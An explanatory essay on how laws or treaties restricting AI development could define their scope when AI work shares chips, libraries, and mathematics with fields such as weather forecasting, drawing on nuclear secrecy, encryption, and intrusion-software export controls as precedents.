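# Defining what a restriction on AI development covers when the work overlaps general software engineering

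## What a restriction on AI development has to define

A restriction on AI development is a law, treaty or company rule that forbids or limits creating or improving AI models, as distinct from using finished ones. Since 2022 governments have limited exports of AI chips and set thresholds on computation, and draft treaties and bills in 2025 and 2026 went further by proposing to forbid some research outright. They usually target either frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, or superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whoever drafts such a rule has to state which work it covers, which is hard because the mathematics, chips and software used in frontier models are also used in much of the rest of computing.

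A Swiss supercomputer used for both weather forecasting and AI training illustrates the difficulty. In 2024 the national weather service moved its forecasts to Alps, a machine at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, according to MeteoSwiss' *The introduction of the new weather model ICON marks a milestone* (2024). The next year a group from the centre and two Swiss universities used Alps to train Apertus, a language model whose code and data are public. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on its successor.

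*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes a slowdown that engineers ran into as they spread training over more machines. They traced it to libfabric, a general library that programs use to send data over fast networks. Certain requests travelled in the default traffic class, where congestion delayed them. The engineers changed libfabric to send those requests in a more suitable class, and the fix is now part of the library for anyone who uses it. By any ordinary reading this was AI development, since the engineers were trying to train a language model, but someone who saw only the changed code could not know that.

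Weather forecasters need the same sort of code. *Operational numerical weather prediction with ICON on GPUs (version 2024.10)* (Lapillonne, Hupp and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting model that cuts the map into pieces, spreads them over many processors and passes results between them as the forecast advances. Scientific programs and AI training use the same exchange operations, according to *Tools-CC-Bench* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One is AllReduce, in which every machine contributes a partial result and receives the total. But a scientific program typically sends hundreds of megabytes or more at a time, while some forms of AI training send tens of megabytes, thousands of times in a single step. Someone watching the network might therefore get a clue about a program's purpose that they would not get from reading the library.

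The hardware does little to distinguish weather forecasting from AI development either. The forecast runs on Nvidia's A100 chips, according to the programme of ISC, a supercomputing conference. The Apertus team did its main training on newer chips but used A100s to prepare data and to test and run models. Coles and colleagues describe the boundary between the weather and machine-learning parts of Alps as "logical rather than physical". Staff move a node (one computer in the cluster) from one part to the other by changing a label, and they did this to lend Apertus extra nodes so it could meet its release deadlines.

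### The making of a frontier model

Developers start by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model, which is the first and largest stage of training. The model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the layers, measures the error in the output, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

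Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Accelerators are chips built to do many calculations in parallel, most often graphics processors (GPUs). Apertus was a smaller project, and its larger version took about three months and 6 million GPU hours, using at most about 4,000 chips at once. Even a project of that size requires distributed training, in which many chips train one model and must exchange results as they go. The network library supports this kind of training.

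Developers then train the model further by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Running the finished model to get answers or actions from it is called inference.

Training and inference overlap more than they used to, which makes it harder to restrict training without also affecting ordinary customers. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce answers before anyone can reward them, so developers run inference as part of training. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and collecting those outputs can look like ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent gains have come increasingly from training after the initial run and from extra computation at the time of use. A restriction that covers only the large initial run therefore leaves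 out a growing share of what makes models better.

### Five places to draw the line

A drafter can define the restricted work by its inputs, subject, or outputs, or by the developer's aim or identity. The rules in the table are invented examples.

| Basis of the line | An illustrative rule | What an enforcer has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | No training run above a set number of operations | Chips, electricity, hours of computation, and the type of job |
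| Research topic | No research on more efficient training methods | Papers, code and experiments, read by someone who understands them |
| Capability of the result | No model that can copy itself to other machines | Tests of a model that exists, or a forecast of how it would do |
| Purpose | No paid work that aims at superintelligence | Job descriptions, plans, messages, testimony |
| Who does the work | No frontier training except by licensed firms | Identity, ownership, and who works for whom |

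Inputs are the easiest to measure because they are physical. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip ran seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. From five seconds of recording, their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, but the method requires a probe on the chip.

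A meter on a whole building is more practical but less informative. In distributed training, all the chips compute and then all exchange results, about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use this cycle to detect training. On simulated data, with an operator who isn't trying to hide the training, their method detects at least 96% of training runs while raising false alarms on 1% of the inference it is compared with. They note that a non-AI program with a similar cycle would also set it off, as could some large batches of inference. A weather model that alternates between computing and exchanging results might in principle set it off too.

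Other signals have similar problems. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart observe that AI programs tend to use less precise number formats than other programs, but that this does not reliably separate training from inference. The Swiss weather model also mixes precisions for speed. Scher and Thiergart consider it more promising to watch for weights that keep changing in memory, though they class this as a method still to be developed. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues likewise write that researchers have yet to identify robust indicators of AI work. Even a perfect instrument of this kind would show only that training was under way, not how capable the model was going to be.

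A restriction defined by research topic covers work that uses few chips, such as a new training method tested on a small model. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Schuett (2019) examined a related approach, which defines the scope by technique. He found such definitions precise, since it is easy to establish whether a system uses reinforcement learning. But they match the danger poorly, because the same technique also trains harmless game-playing programs.

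Capability is closer to what people fear, but it becomes observable late. The essay *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, from September 2025, discusses proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some campaigners define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A court could not apply that definition until the harm had happened. The lawyer would instead ban precursors, meaning measurable abilities that lead towards the catastrophe, such as autonomous replication and systematic deception. The model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The comparison makes AI abilities seem somewhat easier to measure than they are, because an inspector can weigh plutonium but there is no agreed unit for deception. A capability test is no use for the engineer with the network library, because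 there is no model to test.

Purpose separates the weather forecaster from the AI developer better than anything else on the list, if someone can establish it. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger tsvibt (2024), who disclaims any expertise in policy, reasonably points out that courts already judge mental states, for instance when they distinguish murder from other killings. On this view, a law could forbid paying someone whose job description mentions making AGI, or conspiring to make it. tsvibt acknowledges that a company can describe the same project as a general scientific tool. Purpose is also hard to apply to the library, because its author may have no particular use in mind.

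Identity is simple to check, at least for a company. Schuett treats whom a regulation binds as a separate question from what it regulates, and one difficult enough to deserve its own paper. Laws that assign duties by role also have to define who provides an "AI model" and who provides an "AI system", but Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found no clear and consistent definitions of these terms. On Alps the roles overlap. The Apertus engineers included staff of the supercomputing centre, Nvidia and the computer maker HPE, and Thomas Schulthess of the centre co-wrote both the Apertus paper and the one on the weather model. If only AI laboratories need a licence, most of these people fall outside the rule, but if suppliers need one too, the rule also covers the people who keep the weather forecast running.

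### Too wide and too narrow

In Schuett's account, a legal definition is over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulation, given the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that it should have included. An over-inclusive definition violates proportionality, the principle that a measure should go no further than its aim requires, while an under-inclusive one makes the rule ineffective. He also wants definitions to be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change, and he concludes that existing definitions of AI do not meet the most important of these requirements. A well-known example of over-inclusion is the European Union's draft AI law of 2021, which, according to *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), classed almost all software as AI. Defining AI as a system that achieves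 its goals would be under-inclusive, because it would leave out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, which is the kind of car a regulator should worry about.

Correcting a rule that covers too much tends to make it cover too little, and vice versa. A rule against software that synchronizes accelerators would cover weather forecasting, so the drafter might add the words "for training AI models". That would exclude forecasting, but it would also exclude a library written for general use that a frontier laboratory later adopts. Changing the words to "capable of use in training AI models" would cover the library, but it would cover forecasting again too. A carve-out, meaning an express exemption, for weather services would fix that. But a weather service could then lawfully publish an improvement that every AI laboratory could use, much as the Apertus fix is available to every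 user of libfabric.

AI development and other software work look alike on the feature the definition uses. As long as they do, widening the definition to cover more AI development also covers more of the other work, and narrowing it misses more AI development. Schuett notes that a definition based on a single technique leaves out too much, while a long list of techniques takes in too much. Kimpson and colleagues face the same tradeoff with their alarm, because making it less sensitive would mean fewer false accusations against operators but more missed training. To reduce both errors at once, a drafter needs a feature that AI development has and other work lacks, and an enforcer needs some way to observe it.

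Five imaginary projects can be used to test a definition. The first is a faster optimisation algorithm, a method for finding the settings that minimise a quantity such as error. It could improve algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a given level of capability requires, but it could also help a statistician fit a curve. The second is a compiler, software that turns a program into instructions for a particular chip, which produces faster code for multiplying matrices. Engineers otherwise often write such code by hand as kernels, small programs that each carry out one heavy operation, and both physicists and AI laboratories need them. The third is a library that synchronises thousands of machines, as on Alps. The fourth is a processor with more memory bandwidth, which lets it fetch numbers from memory faster. Weather forecasters might gain more from it than the Apertus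 team would have, since Lapillonne and colleagues describe atmospheric models as doing little arithmetic per memory access, while Coles and colleagues sped up training by shifting power from memory to computation. The fifth is a tool that finds security flaws, which could protect a hospital's records or a laboratory's weights.

### What depends on the scope

People who might build AI systems mainly fear a definition that is too broad, particularly if it carries criminal penalties. American courts can strike down a law so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning", a 1926 Supreme Court phrase that Schuett quotes. This offers some protection, but only after a prosecution or lawsuit, and a cautious university or employer may drop a project long before then. tsvibt considers this chilling effect part of a ban's purpose, arguing that researchers want to publish and do work their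 society approves of, so a ban could slow AGI research even if people were physically able to evade it. The argument is plausible for people trying to build AGI, but harder to accept for someone improving a compiler, who would also be discouraged even though the ban was not meant to stop that work.

Those who want the restriction worry more about gaps. The lawyer's essay compares AI companies to multinationals that stay just within the tax laws while avoiding most of the tax they would otherwise owe. On this view, an AGI ban that companies could avoid to the same degree would fail, because development would continue and one success might be enough for disaster. Ordinary criminal law can tolerate fuzzy definitions because society survives a wrong verdict in a murder trial, however tragic. For AGI, the lawyer wants sharp thresholds, penalties too heavy to write off as a business cost, and strict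 liability, meaning liability regardless of intent.

Under strict liability, a company could not escape the restriction by calling its project a scientific tool. But an engineer who wrote a library for weather forecasting would also lose their best defence, that they never intended to build AGI. Protection for innocent engineers would depend entirely on where the drafter set the threshold. Requiring intent would make them much safer, but it would also protect a company that keeps its intentions out of writing.

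## Earlier limits on knowledge and software, 1946 to 2022

After the Second World War, American legislators had to decide what nuclear scientists could publish, which meant choosing between wide and narrow definitions of research. A bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 left "basic scientific information" free and restricted "related technical information". Congress struggled to separate the two, according to Quist's history of American secrecy rules, *Security Classification of Information*, and the final law dropped the distinction.

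### Nuclear secrecy

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined "restricted data" broadly, as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with all data on producing fissionable material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using it to generate power. Data could be excluded only if a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, judged it safe to publish.

Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that anything that meets the definition is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it with private money. A scientist could produce a result and then lack the clearance to possess it. Ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official decides that it needs protection. Quist points out that the government can remove information from the Restricted Data category but has no power to add it.

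Congress defined restricted data broadly but made the crime narrower. Disclosing the data was an offence under the Act only if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that the data would be used that way. The lawyer who wants strict liability for building AGI would instead set a sharp threshold and require no proof of intent.

The Act restricted materials more precisely than information. The Commission owned all fissionable material and most of the plants that could make it. But a private laboratory could own production equipment if it was useful for research and, in the Commission's opinion, too slow to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress set no comparable threshold for information, and it is hard to see what unit it could have used.

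Congress also made rules for inventions with both nuclear and ordinary uses. An invention "useful solely" for making fissionable material or atomic weapons could not get a patent. One with other uses could, but the patent gave its owner no rights over the nuclear uses, and the inventor had to describe the invention to the Commission unless a patent application already did. A better vacuum pump could therefore have remained an ordinary commercial product. These rules handle shared technology more carefully than the definition of restricted data does, but they depend on dividing a patent right by use, which can't be done with knowledge of how the pump works.

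The wide definition affected people outside the government. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and they complied, although it had earlier given them permits. The centrifuge request fits the law's purpose fairly well, since the hard part of making a bomb is getting enriched uranium, but it shows that a company could lose a lawful research programme.

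The Act's wording also named the manufacture and use of weapons but not their design, which Congress added in 1954. The Act did not apply to scientists in other countries. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the Act, with help from wartime spies.

By 1954 American companies wanted to build power reactors, and Congress replaced the Act. Quist finds that the new definition of Restricted Data differed only slightly from the old one, but the test for releasing information changed. Under the old Act, the Commission could release data only if publication would not harm national security. The new Act let it release data if there was no "undue risk" and required it to keep reviewing what it held. In 1955 the Commission also began giving businesses permits to see some of the secret data. Much more information became available under almost the same definition, so the statute's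 definition is a poor guide to what the rule covered in practice.

### The Progressive case

The main legal test came in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine, to stop it from publishing an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret". The government argued that even facts from public sources could become secret once someone combined them. Goodale (1979), in a *New York Law Journal* column called *‘Born Classified’*, noted that under this theory the government did not need to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

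In March 1979, Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted an injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He found that the article contained ideas vital to a hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. He accepted that building a bomb also takes heavy industry and skilled staff.

 

Even so, Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". To show how much a basic idea can matter, he described French physicists in the 1930s who mistakenly left neutron multiplication out of an equation, which nobody noticed for about a year.

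Warren found the statute "not vague or overbroad" as applied to this article. He also reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. The lawyer's essay on AGI relies on much the same comparison.

The magazine then learned that two government reports describing hydrogen bombs had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years, because officials had declassified them by mistake. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin kept the injunction. Warren held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and that recent press articles were too speculative to count. But others soon published essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case. Morland recalls that his article appeared unaltered in the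 November issue, six months late.

No appeals court decided whether the government may suppress something that a private citizen worked out independently. Quist knows of no other case in which the government went to court over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. Rules from 1998 also made the power harder to use, since only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information, and they must do it personally and in writing. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

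### Secrecy orders on inventions

Congress took a different approach to other fields in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which relies on case-by-case review rather than a list of forbidden subjects. Defence agencies inspect patent applications, and if an agency thinks that publishing one would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but officials can renew it repeatedly. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022.

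Reviewing inventions one at a time avoids the need for a definition in advance, but reviewers still make mistakes. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device. The government lifted it within months, after he and his university objected. The system also covers only people who apply for patents, so it misses researchers who publish without applying and companies that keep their methods as trade secrets.

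### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled its export under the same list as tanks. The list defined the software by capability, covering software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information or information systems", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996). Banks and spies both needed that capability. The list made some exceptions, such as for cash machines and certain mass-market programs.

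Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. It was based on a hash function, a procedure that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, often to check whether anyone has altered the file. In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether Snuffle and an academic paper about it were on the list. Officials replied that Snuffle was on the list, describing it as a stand-alone algorithm, but that a commercial product containing it might not be. The research could therefore face a stricter rule than a product built from it.

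Bernstein asked again in July 1993, this time listing the paper, two programs and two sets of instructions separately. Officials answered that all five were defence articles. In June 1995, after he sued, they said they had meant only the two programs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it "disquieting" that officials had apparently treated the paper as a defence article for nearly two years. An ordinary researcher had little chance of reading the list correctly if the agency in charge of it could misread it for that long.

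The regulations exempted principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges and universities", published information, and fundamental research. But these exemptions for academic work applied only to "technical data". Officials classed the code itself as a "defense article", like a piece of equipment, so publishing it could not exempt it from the regulations. In December 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel found the academic exemptions too vague, but not the term "defense article". She also held that requiring a licence to publish encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication.

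Officials also had trouble distinguishing code from text. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book with encryption code printed in it, and they said yes. When he asked about a diskette containing the same code, they classed it as a munition. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to overturn the decision. It held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what officials put on the munitions list, and it rejected Karn's constitutional claims.

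In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration, part of the Commerce Department, took over non-military encryption under a rule called *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*. *Machine readable form* (Karn 1997), a mailing-list post, pointed out that printed code remained exempt. Activists used the exemption to export the code of PGP 5, an encryption program. *Publish and be scanned*, in The Irish Times, reported that they bought the code as 6,000 pages in twelve printed volumes, took the books to Norway and scanned them. By August 1997 the code was on a University of Oslo website, according to Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*. The control had already failed by then, because a copy had reached a Dutch server without any books, so the scanning mainly provided a legal argument for the export.

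### Source code as speech

Bernstein won again in May 1999, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The government argued that it was controlling what code does to a computer, not the ideas the code expresses. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, and that source code keeps its constitutional protection even though it also has a function.

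This decision was narrower than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that governments cannot restrict code. It covered source code as cryptographers use it and did not settle the status of the machine-readable version. Fletcher objected above all to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once a case went to the president, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. A system with clear criteria, short deadlines and judicial review might have survived.

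In September 1999, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its export rules, and a judge dismissed what was left of the lawsuit in 2003. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code, but it left the lower court to consider whether the export rules were lawful.

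In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration relaxed its controls with *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which allowed exports of any encryption product to companies and individuals, and of retail products to governments as well. According to USIA (2000), a US government news report, exporters could also send source code abroad without a licence, but commercial sales to seven countries on the State Department's terrorism list remained prohibited. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States.

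The controls left ordinary foreign customers with worse security. In the 1990s American companies complied by selling weaker versions of their browsers abroad, while determined users could download PGP. In 2015, after the rule had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### Intrusion software

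The next attempt concerned tools for breaking into computers. In December 2013 the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to their control list. They were responding to reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

Under their definition, the software had to be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's "protective countermeasures". It also had to either extract or modify data, or modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the computer would run instructions from outside. The definition did not mention spying or whether the computer's owner had agreed.

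An engineer who wants to prove to a web browser's maker that a flaw is serious usually writes an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to make the browser do something it shouldn't, such as open the calculator. Modern computers have protections against this, such as shuffling the layout of memory and blocking data from running as code, so a working exploit usually has to defeat those countermeasures. It then diverts the browser from its normal path and runs the engineer's instructions. The exploit therefore satisfies both parts of the definition, although the engineer is trying to get the flaw fixed.

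The drafters had foreseen some of this, so they controlled the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. This spared a victim who unknowingly carried an infected laptop across a border. But the penetration-testing kits that companies use to attack their own networks also generate and deliver exploits. An explanation of how to build the exploit could count as technology for developing it, so the engineer might need a licence to send that explanation to the browser maker's office abroad. Exemptions for debuggers and reverse-engineering tools did not solve the problem.

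The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015. It would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada, with a policy of presumptive denial for products that used flaws unknown to the software's maker. The department received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Google said that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders in emails, bug reports and chat. Critics also pointed out that, because published information was exempt, an engineer could publish an exploit without a licence but might need one to warn the manufacturer privately, which is safer.

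Officials answered that only information on developing the intrusion software would need a licence, not information about a flaw, its causes or how to test for it. The distinction was reasonable in principle, but security researchers often use an exploit to show that a flaw matters. In early 2016 the government agreed to seek changes to the international text instead of adopting its proposal.

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members added exceptions for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", which let engineers share technology with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. The members also exempted certain tools for updating software with the owner's permission, and changed the broad terms "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control". They kept a definition based on what software does, but added exceptions based on why people share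 it and with whom.

The United States published its rule in October 2021, put it into effect in March 2022 and finalised it that May. The rule included a licence exception for most cybersecurity exports, with tighter conditions for some governments and destinations. Exporters could not use the exception if they had reason to know that someone would use the product on a system without its owner's authorisation. This condition separated penetration testers from spies, a distinction missing from the original definition about eight years earlier.

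The control also failed to stop some of the exports it was meant to prevent. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak had exposed the company's customers. The control already covered the product and the licensing authority had approved its export, so better wording would not have fixed the problem.

The tool that finds security flaws, one of the five test projects, would probably have stayed outside the 2013 control if it only reported flaws. If it also generated working exploits to confirm them, the control could have covered it.

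### Software for reading satellite images

In January 2020 the Commerce Department went to the other extreme with a control on AI software for geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. It applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network then standard in image recognition, to analyse such images automatically. The software also had to meet four conditions at once:

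- It had a graphical interface in which users could pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples.
- It reduced variation among the examples by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained the network on those examples.
- It used the trained network to find objects by matching their rotational patterns.

A company needed a licence to export such a program to any country except Canada. The requirement did not apply if the program failed any one of the conditions. A company could therefore avoid it by removing the graphical interface and letting customers type commands, leaving out the step that standardised rotation, or using another type of network. In October 2020 Google researchers showed that a transformer, the design behind modern language models, could match the best convolutional networks at classifying images.

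The interface condition is the strangest if the aim was to keep the capability from foreign armies. A news report quoted by the blog Fulcra called the ban "extremely narrow" and explained that such an interface makes programs easier for non-technical users, but a foreign army can hire programmers who don't need one. The conditions make more sense if officials wanted to cover a particular kind of finished product and leave general image-recognition research alone. The ban did leave that research alone, since an ordinary machine-learning library would not have met the definition.

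The department extended the temporary control in January 2021 and again a year later. The control was so easy to avoid that it provides little evidence about whether a narrow definition can work.

### Why nuclear secrets were easier to keep

Neither nuclear secrecy nor cryptography shows whether research in general can be restricted, because the conditions were so different. People who think governments can restrict AI research often cite nuclear secrecy, and those who think they can't cite cryptography. Both precedents have come up in arguments over draft AI treaties, and cryptography became topical again in 2026 because of a dispute over AI companies' research on it.

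Physical materials are the clearest difference. Someone who learned how a hydrogen bomb worked still needed a large industry and fissionable material, which the American government owned, while someone who obtained PGP needed only a computer. Warren noted that just five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, about 26 years after the first American test. This slow spread doesn't show that secrecy alone worked, since the materials and the expense would have slowed other countries anyway.

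The best evidence that secrecy itself can matter comes from before the 1946 Act, when very few people were involved. In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission, and journal editors cooperated. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. By the 1990s cryptography had academic researchers in many countries, so a similar agreement would have been much harder to reach.

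Civilian demand probably did the most to loosen both systems. Congress opened reactor technology when companies wanted to sell electricity, and the government stopped restricting most encryption when businesses needed it for the internet. Weapon designs, which have no civilian customers, stayed secret. Frontier AI resembles both nuclear technology and encryption. Training needs large numbers of scarce chips, which a government can count, but the methods spread through papers and code, and civilian demand is already very large.

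## How AI development came to share its tools with the rest of computing, 2007 to 2026

The civilian demand that led to looser controls on reactors and encryption also paid for most of the tools that AI developers now use. The video game market financed the chips, numerical analysts worked out much of the mathematics decades ago, and supercomputing centres learned to run thousands of machines as one. AI companies have since spent so much on these tools that many improvements now pass from AI to science and business.

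### Graphics chips

A graphics processor draws a picture by repeating the same small calculation for many pixels at once. Scientists realised that it could do other repetitive arithmetic, but at first they had to write their calculations as drawing instructions. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for programming its graphics chips in a version of the ordinary programming language C. The programmer writes one function, and the chip runs thousands of copies of it on different data.

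Chemists used CUDA to simulate molecules, oil companies to process seismic surveys and banks to price options. AI researchers became important customers only after 2012, when a team at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming cards and easily won a prominent competition. Neural networks suit these chips because most of the work in each layer is multiplying a table of weights by a table of inputs, and the chip can calculate the entries of the answer separately.

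Someone drafting a restriction on AI in 2007 would have had little reason to include CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general-purpose programs on its graphics chips, although it probably did more for AI than most of that year's AI research. Using CUDA still doesn't show that a program is AI, since the Swiss weather service has used the same type of Nvidia chip as the team that built the Apertus language model.

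### Matrix multiplication and linear programming

Mathematicians call these tables matrices. To multiply two n × n matrices by the school method, a computer does n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, instead of 64. The AI system AlphaEvolve has since found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

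AlphaEvolve starts from a working program and an evaluator, a script that scores changed versions of the program. Language models suggest changes, the evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best correct versions go into a database that supplies material for the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the selection also preserves some variety among the programs. Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists a chemical company, a games studio and a warehouse operator among the early users.

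Theorists are more interested in how the work grows as matrices get larger. They look for the smallest exponent such that the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows as n to that power. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the best known bound on this exponent in August 2026, using a program that takes about five hours on a single GPU. In October OpenAI lowered it further by proving that the exponent is at most 9/4, a result listed in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Methods of this kind have usually had such large overheads that they are faster only on matrices too big for any real computer, so AI programs still mostly use the method taught in school, carefully arranged. A ban on research into faster matrix multiplication would still cover these proofs.

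Linear programming is a better test because so many businesses use it. A linear program finds the best value of a quantity, such as the cost of moving goods from warehouses to shops, when every cost and limit is a simple sum of the amounts involved. George Dantzig invented the simplex method for these problems while working for the US Air Force. Nearly 80 years later, the method is still among the most widely used tools for supply-chain decisions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

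Mathematicians already had an algorithm, the ellipsoid method, that could solve any linear program in weakly polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, where the size includes the number of digits in the data. Writing the same data to more decimal places can therefore mean more arithmetic operations, as well as slower ones. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, found by AI, on 24 November 2026.

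OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that day. The possible solutions to a linear program form a many-sided shape, and the simplex method, as theorists usually describe it, moves from corner to corner along the edges. The conjecture was that a reasonably short route always exists. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts expects the disproof to have little practical effect, since the smallest counterexample has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions and real simplex programs don't move this way. She is discussing the conjecture, not the new algorithm, but a better worst-case guarantee doesn't necessarily make a program faster either, and she told Quanta Magazine that the simplex method "has always run fast".

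The new algorithm's effect on AI training, if any, is unknown, and there is no obvious way it could be large. Training a language model isn't a linear program, because the error is not a linear function of the weights. A faster solver might help a data centre schedule its jobs, in the same way it would help an airline schedule its crews. Even so, a rule against research on "more efficient optimisation algorithms" would cover the algorithm. The first of the five test projects, a faster optimisation algorithm, could be this one or one much more directly related to training.

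### Muon

Muon, an optimiser, is much closer. An optimiser is the part of a training program that uses the gradient (the change to the weights that would reduce the error fastest) to update the weights. For years most developers of language models used AdamW, which sets each weight's update separately, based on the size of that weight's recent gradients.

In 2024, Keller Jordan and six others published Muon, an optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It combines recent gradients into one matrix, which can be described as a set of directions, each with a strength called a singular value. One direction is often far stronger than the rest. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so each update moves the weights further along the weaker directions than it otherwise would.

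Doing this exactly is slow, so Muon uses an approximation called the Newton–Schulz iteration. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) traces the method to papers from 1970 and 1971. One version it gives as an example applies the formula 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵ to each strength x five times. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after the first step and 0.999 after the second, while one of 0.003 reaches only about 0.1 after all five. The program can apply the formula to the whole matrix without working out the individual strengths, using ordinary matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do well.

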